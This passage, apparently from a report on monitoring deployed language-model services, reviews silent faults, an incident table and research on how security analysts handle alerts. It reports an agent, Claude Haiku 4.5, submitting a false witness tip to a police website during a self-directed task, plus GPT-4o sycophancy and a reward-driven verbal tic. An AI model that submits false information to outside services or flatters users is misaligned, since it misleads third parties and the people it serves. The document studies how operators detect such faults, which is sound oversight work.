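Some faults are visible only across many answers, because no single answer is wrong. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that staff started to look for verbal tics after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

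The numbers didn't seem alarming, and the company began searching seriously for a cause only after GPT-5.4 produced another rise. It then split the traffic by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

That pointed to the training of the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because later training reused text the model had written. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it acquired the habit too. OpenAI then added an instruction against it to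 the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

Counting words takes very little computation, and in a large service the counts are precise. If 40 answers in a million normally contain "goblin", a 175% increase brings the number to 110. Chance alone would usually move it by only six or seven, so one day's traffic would be enough to detect the change.

It is hard to know which word to count. An operator could compare the frequency of every word before and after each release, but with 50,000 words and a false alarm rate of 0.1% for each, about 50 would trigger false alarms. Many more would rise for harmless reasons, such as a new film about goblins. Sending both versions the same prompts would remove the effect of changes in what users ask about, and staff could then read examples of the words that had risen most. They would still have to decide which ones matter. When OpenAI looked for other creatures,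 it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were relevant.

### An action that nobody reported

Agents can also act on people who never see the conversation and so can't give feedback on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of such actions, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) dates one case to 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip from a supposed witness on a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. The model was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

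The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and told the police on 7 October. The police hadn't known about it until then, so the discovery didn't come from a police complaint. A rule that listed every form an agent submitted to an outside website could have shown a reviewer the tip the same day, although an agent that works on web pages may submit many harmless forms.

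Operators can find old incidents only if they keep the traces. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January incident that staff found in August, when they scanned stored transcripts that an earlier search had missed.

### How far to trust these accounts

The cases above include twelve faults at four companies, and people noticed at least nine of them before any automated monitor did. These cases overrepresent faults that monitors missed, because companies tend to explain a fault in public when users have already complained about it in public. If a monitor stops a bad release after five minutes, there is usually nothing to explain. In Microsoft's internal records, which don't depend on publicity, automated monitors found most of the incidents in generative AI services, though few of the severe ones were silent faults. Neither kind of record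 includes faults that nobody noticed, so the longest delays are probably missing.

The number of reports from each company is a poor guide to its reliability. IsDown's *LLM Providers Status Report* (2026) warns that providers follow different rules about what to report, so a company with a longer list may only be more open. Half of the twelve faults come from Anthropic's two long accounts of its own bugs. Public collections can't correct for this uneven reporting, because they rely largely on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Glitch Disrupts User Interactions with Nonsensical Outputs* lists five reports about a widely shared fault, but an AI system that misstated an online shop's return period would probably attract none.

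Hindsight also makes the signals look clearer than they were. The bug that appeared on 5 August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests to one model at the time, and some of the complaints from early August may have had nothing to do with it. Those complaints look like an obvious warning now because everyone knows about the bug. The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o looks just as significant now, but no one has published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well.

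The same problem applies to any monitor proposed after an incident, including those suggested here. An operator can test such a monitor by running it on stored logs from the incident and from many ordinary weeks, then counting the alarms in both. Anthropic did the first half of this test with its automated code reviewer. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic's account doesn't include how many false warnings Opus 4.7 gives on harmless changes.

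Some of the proposed monitors are less exposed to this objection because they track events that almost never happen in a healthy system: a short request going to a long-context server, the live prompt differing from the approved one, or the most likely token dropping off the list. Such checks should cause few false alarms even across millions of interactions. But each covers only one kind of fault, which somebody has to anticipate.

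In the table, a dash means that there is no figure or signal to report.

| Fault | Cause | Share affected | First signal | Delay | Monitor that might have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT nonsense, February 2024 | Wrong calculations on some graphics processors | – | Users' reports | Less than a day | Perplexity of sampled answers, computed by a healthy copy |
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Combined training changes, including a reward based on ratings | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT after the rollout | Testers' unease before launch | 3 days after the rollout began | Sycophancy test before launch |
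| Grok's off-topic answers, May 2025 | Unauthorised prompt change | – | Users' reports | A few hours | Comparison of the live prompt with the approved one |
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | Requests sent to the wrong type of server | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later 16% | Users' reports | 30 days to the fix | Count of short requests on long-context servers |
| Claude's stray characters, August 2025 | Misconfigured TPU servers | – | Users' reports | 2 to 8 days to the fix, depending on the model | Count of unexpected alphabets |
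| Claude's token selection, August 2025 | Ranking shortcut that dropped the likeliest token | – | Users' reports | 9 to 18 days to the fix, depending on the model | Recomputed rankings on another processor |
| ChatGPT's goblins, November 2025 | Training reward for a nerdy style | 2.5% of responses gave 66.7% of mentions | Users' complaints about tone, then a researcher's hunch | Weeks to notice, months to explain | Word counts on the same prompts before and after a release |
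| Amigo AI's garbled text, January 2026 | Hardware fault combined with a prompt change | About 0.1% of messages in one region | – | – | Count of garbled messages by region |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | Deliberate change of default | Users who kept the default | Users' reports | 34 days to the reversal | Comparison group on the old setting |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Deletion repeated on every turn | Sessions idle for over an hour | Users' reports | 15 days to the fix | Cache misses in resumed sessions |
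| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | Instruction to write less | – | Broader evaluation, with a 3% drop | 4 days to the reversal | The same evaluation before launch |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Instructions that didn't rule out submitting forms | One form | Anthropic's own discovery | 72 days | List of forms submitted to outside websites |

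## Studies of the people who handle the alerts

In most of these incidents, the operator had no alarm to act on, but other operators have ignored alarms they did have. In 2013, attackers put malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. Target's new detection tool detected it, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) open *99% False Positives*, their study of security operations centres, with this case. These centres are the teams that handle an organisation's security alarms. Researchers have studied them for much longer than they have studied people who review conversations with language models, so much of the evidence comes from security.

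### From alarm to label

When a detector flags a conversation at the shop, someone has to do four things:

1. Decide how urgent the alarm is and whether it duplicates an earlier one. This is called triage.
2. Read the session, along with the order record and the help pages the agent used.
3. Decide whether the agent made a mistake, and how serious it was.
4. Put things right, and record a label that engineers can use to adjust the threshold or retrain the detector.

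An alarm about a full disk is quick to handle because it names the machine and anyone can check the disk. An alarm about a conversation may come with only a score, so the reviewer has to start reading the conversation to find out whether it is urgent. Duplicates are also hard to spot, because two conversations with the same fault may have few words in common. Even after reading everything, reviewers may reasonably disagree on the verdict.

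Suppose a customer writes three weeks after delivery that her headphones keep cutting out and asks whether she can still return them. The agent replies that it is too late, because the shop takes back opened headphones for only 14 days, and explains how to reset the wireless connection. She writes "fine, I'll try that" and leaves.

One reviewer marks the conversation as normal because the customer asked about a return, the agent gave the right number of days, and a reset is a sensible thing to try. Another marks it as faulty because headphones that cut out may be defective, and the agent never mentioned the shop's separate procedure for defective goods. To this reviewer, "fine" sounds like someone giving up. The two agree on what happened and have read the same policy, but they disagree about how much an agent should volunteer, which the policy doesn't cover.

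Their disagreement can also damage the detector. If the shop stores only the label "faulty", a detector trained on it may start to flag correct answers about the 14-day limit. The shop could settle this case with a rule that the agent must mention the defects procedure whenever a customer describes a malfunction, but staff would have to relabel older conversations to match.

When faults are rare, a simple percentage hides such disagreements. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each marks 20 as faulty, but only ten of these are the same. They agree on 980 conversations, or 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer marked 2% at random, then

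$$p_e = 0.02^2 + 0.98^2 = 0.9608, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Even simpler judgements can fall well short of 1. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.636 for three people who sorted survey answers by the field in which a company used its agent, such as finance or technology.

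### What security analysts say about false alarms

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often report attacks that didn't happen, and two disagreed. Estimates of the share of alerts that were real threats varied widely. One respondent said one in 100 of the alerts investigated, and another said 50 in 200. The "99%" in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate.

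Most of that 99% were benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected what it was meant to detect but there was a legitimate reason for it. The interviewees distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened. One rule flags outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. Another flags database commands in network traffic, including "drop table", which deletes data. One client sold a piece of furniture with that name, so every sale set off an alarm. The analyst said the centre couldn't turn the rule off, presumably because real attacks use the same words.

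This distinction also applies to language models. The shop's smartwatch questions were a benign trigger because they really were new, so the baseline needs updating. If an LLM judge misreads the returns policy and flags a correct answer, that is a false alarm, and the shop needs a better judge. If reviewers record both as "false positive", engineers may just raise the threshold, which solves neither problem and hides some real faults.

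Analysts also need to know what is going on in the business. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Another analyst was puzzled when a client's traffic stopped on a Friday, not knowing that the client had a different working week. The shop's reviewers would likewise save time if the marketing team told them about the smartwatch before its launch.

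Analysts valued alarms more when they combined several sources and less when they gave no reason. This is a problem for detectors based on embeddings or activations, which may output only a single number. Showing the reviewer the most similar normal conversations next to the flagged one might help, though Alahmadi and colleagues didn't test this.

Security staff don't all see false alarms as a major problem. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found disagreements between managers and analysts. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that its interviewees did not consider false positives a significant issue. Interviewees in the two studies may have used the term differently, since an analyst who counts a benign trigger as a correct detection will report few false positives. Both studies rely on what people said in interviews. Alahmadi and colleagues also recruited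 through senior staff they could reach, mostly at security companies in Europe.

Logs give a firmer idea of the volume. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts over four years from one centre that protects a supercomputing facility. That is about 79,000 a day, too many for anyone to read by hand. The facility's incident reports record 227 real attacks in 20 years, or about 11 a year. One attack can set off many alerts, so these figures don't show what share of the alerts came from real attacks.

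Two differences limit what language-model operators can learn from security. Many security alerts come from the same few rules, so an analyst who recognises that one alert came from the sale of a drop table can close all the similar alerts, whereas conversations differ even when they contain the same fault. Disputes about conversations are also harder to settle, because the two reviewers in the headphone example could search every log the shop keeps and still disagree.

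### Missing the real case

People who see hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, an effect often called alert fatigue. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on security analysts, cites earlier research in which people did worse when real events were rare and false alarms common. It also notes that few quantitative experiments have tested security analysts. The Target case fits the pattern, and Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that Target's staff may have been sceptical of the new tool. But one case can't show that earlier false alarms were the cause.

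The closest measurement for language-model agents is Anthropic's study of paid testers, most of whom failed to reject a planted dangerous command. That result alone doesn't show how many would have caught it if dangerous commands had been common, so it doesn't establish whether the failures came from fatigue, carelessness or a lack of technical knowledge.

Trained staff do better but still make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of one security operations centre judged whether real alarms from their own systems pointed to real problems. They were right 83% of the time.

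That accuracy would be far too low for the service with a million interactions a day, whose detector raised 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If reviewers judged 83% of each kind correctly, they would confirm about 75 real faults and wrongly confirm about 1,700 normal interactions as faults. Only 4% of the confirmed faults would be real. The actual result would probably be better, because many false alarms are obvious and an overall accuracy of 83% could combine very different rates for real and false alarms, but a study of 12 people is too small to establish how much better.

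The employees also rarely justified their verdicts correctly, even when the verdicts were right. An engineer improving a detector needs the reason as well as the label. The shop could ask reviewers to copy the policy sentence that the agent contradicted, which would take longer but give a second reviewer something to check.

An operator can measure its own reviewers' recall by adding known faults to their queue. If it added one a day and reviewers caught 70 of the first 100, it would know they miss roughly three in ten faults of that kind. The planted faults should include subtle ones, such as a wrong number of days, or the measured recall will be too high.

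### What teams say they do and what researchers have measured

Pan and colleagues asked developers how they check agents in practice. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people between April and November 2025, then focused on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% said people check the agent's output, and 52% said they use an LLM judge. With so few answers, the true share that uses human checks could be from about 57% to 86%.

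The abstract's claim that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation" is stronger than the survey supports. Respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share who use human checks at all, and some of them may rely more on other methods.

In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. The judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts receive the low-confidence answers plus a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, experts would never see the judge's errors on answers with high confidence scores.

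Many of these teams check an agent's work before it takes effect, instead of reviewing alarms afterwards. In one company, the agent suggests a fix for a failing system and an engineer carries it out. This is practical when an agent has few users, and 43% of the deployed agents served only hundreds, but the shop couldn't have staff approve a million answers a day.

Pan and colleagues recorded what teams do but did not measure how many errors the human checks catch. Such measurements are rare. Of the 78 monitoring approaches and tools that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, only two came with a user study. Companies that sell monitoring tools make larger claims with less support. For example, Sentry reports that its product speeds up the resolution of incidents by 20–30%, but Naveed and colleagues list this claim among those that had no formal evaluation.

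In the sources they reviewed, software usually detects problems and raises alerts, while people set up the monitors and investigate what they find. The most common difficulty was locating the cause of a problem, mentioned in 31 sources. Unclear responsibilities or missing skills were mentioned in 30, and badly chosen thresholds and poor alerts in 15. Adding more detectors could make matters worse for a team with these problems, since people would have to investigate each new alarm.

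Participants in NIST's workshops raised the same problem of responsibility. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" one of them asked. Others wanted to know how to divide the work between human annotators and LLM judges, and who should remedy an incident. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers and found that human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that research lags behind what practitioners need. The comments come from near-verbatim notes, so they are good evidence of what worries practitioners but not of how often these problems occur.

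The EU AI Act assigns part of the responsibility for monitoring. Providers of high-risk AI systems must collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime. Deployers must monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so operators need to check which date now applies to them.

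### Help from language models

Security analysts have used language models more to understand alerts than to judge them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes a field study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common use, at 31%, was to find out what a computer command did, followed by writing and editing text at 22%. According to *REFINE* (2026), a paper on automated triage, analysts mainly want help with understanding rather than a decision. But GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so analysts may now be willing to delegate more.

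Other systems do make the decision. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT, which learns from analysts' past actions, closes harmless alerts automatically and passes on critical ones. It cites AACT as reducing workload while missing few real threats. But a system that imitates analysts will also learn their mistakes, and those mistakes won't count as errors if researchers use the analysts' verdicts as the correct answers.

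*REFINE* points out that an organisation's triage criteria also shift over time, while most automated systems keep a fixed policy. A system trained on old decisions then applies outdated criteria, like an LLM judge with an outdated returns policy. Reviewers would have to correct a few of its verdicts before it could learn the change, so they would need to keep reading some of the alerts it closes.

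### Ways to reduce the load

Grouping related alerts has the most support. Analysts trust combined alarms more, and combining signals greatly reduced alerts in the two-day security test described earlier. Security signals are easy to combine when they concern the same machine or account. The shop could group flagged answers by the help page the agent used. If 200 answers drew on the page that leaves out the rule for opened headphones, a reviewer could read five of them, find the cause and correct the page. But a group may also contain a few unrelated faults, which nobody would then read. Naveed and colleagues still list merging alerts from a single failure as an open problem.

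Operators can also put less urgent changes in a daily digest instead of interrupting someone for each one. None of these studies tested digests, but the effect of the delay can be estimated. A fault that starts at a random time waits 12 hours on average for the next digest. If it affects 0.8% of a million daily interactions, the delay allows about 4,000 more bad answers. The delay would matter little for a gradual increase in answer length, but an agent issuing unauthorised refunds needs an immediate alert.

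A review budget fixes the number of alerts that staff read each day, so that they have time to read each one properly. Suppose the shop can review 200. If it took the 200 highest scores, alerts about the smartwatch launch would fill the list. It could instead take 150 high-scoring alerts, with no more than 20 on any one topic, and choose the other 50 at random from all traffic. The *Signals* test gives some evidence that such selection helps, because simple rules found more useful traces than random choice did, but its customers were simulated. Unread alerts may still matter, so the shop should count them. A growing number means it needs more reviewers or a better detector.

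Suppression rules make the monitor ignore a known harmless pattern, such as questions about pairing the smartwatch. They work immediately, which makes it easy to add too many. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that suppressions of false positives accumulate and persist in sets of security detection rules. A team that adds two suppression rules a week will have 104 after a year if it never removes any, but only about nine active at a time if each expires after 30 days.

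An old suppression rule can hide a new fault. If a software update in the third month makes the agent give the wrong pairing instructions, a permanent rule would hide the resulting alarms. A rule with an expiry date would have lapsed by then, unless someone had renewed it without checking the alarms it hid. To prevent that, the shop could require a reviewer to read ten of the hidden alarms before renewing a rule. It should also keep each rule narrow, for example by suppressing alarms about the new topic but not alarms about wrong answers on that topic.
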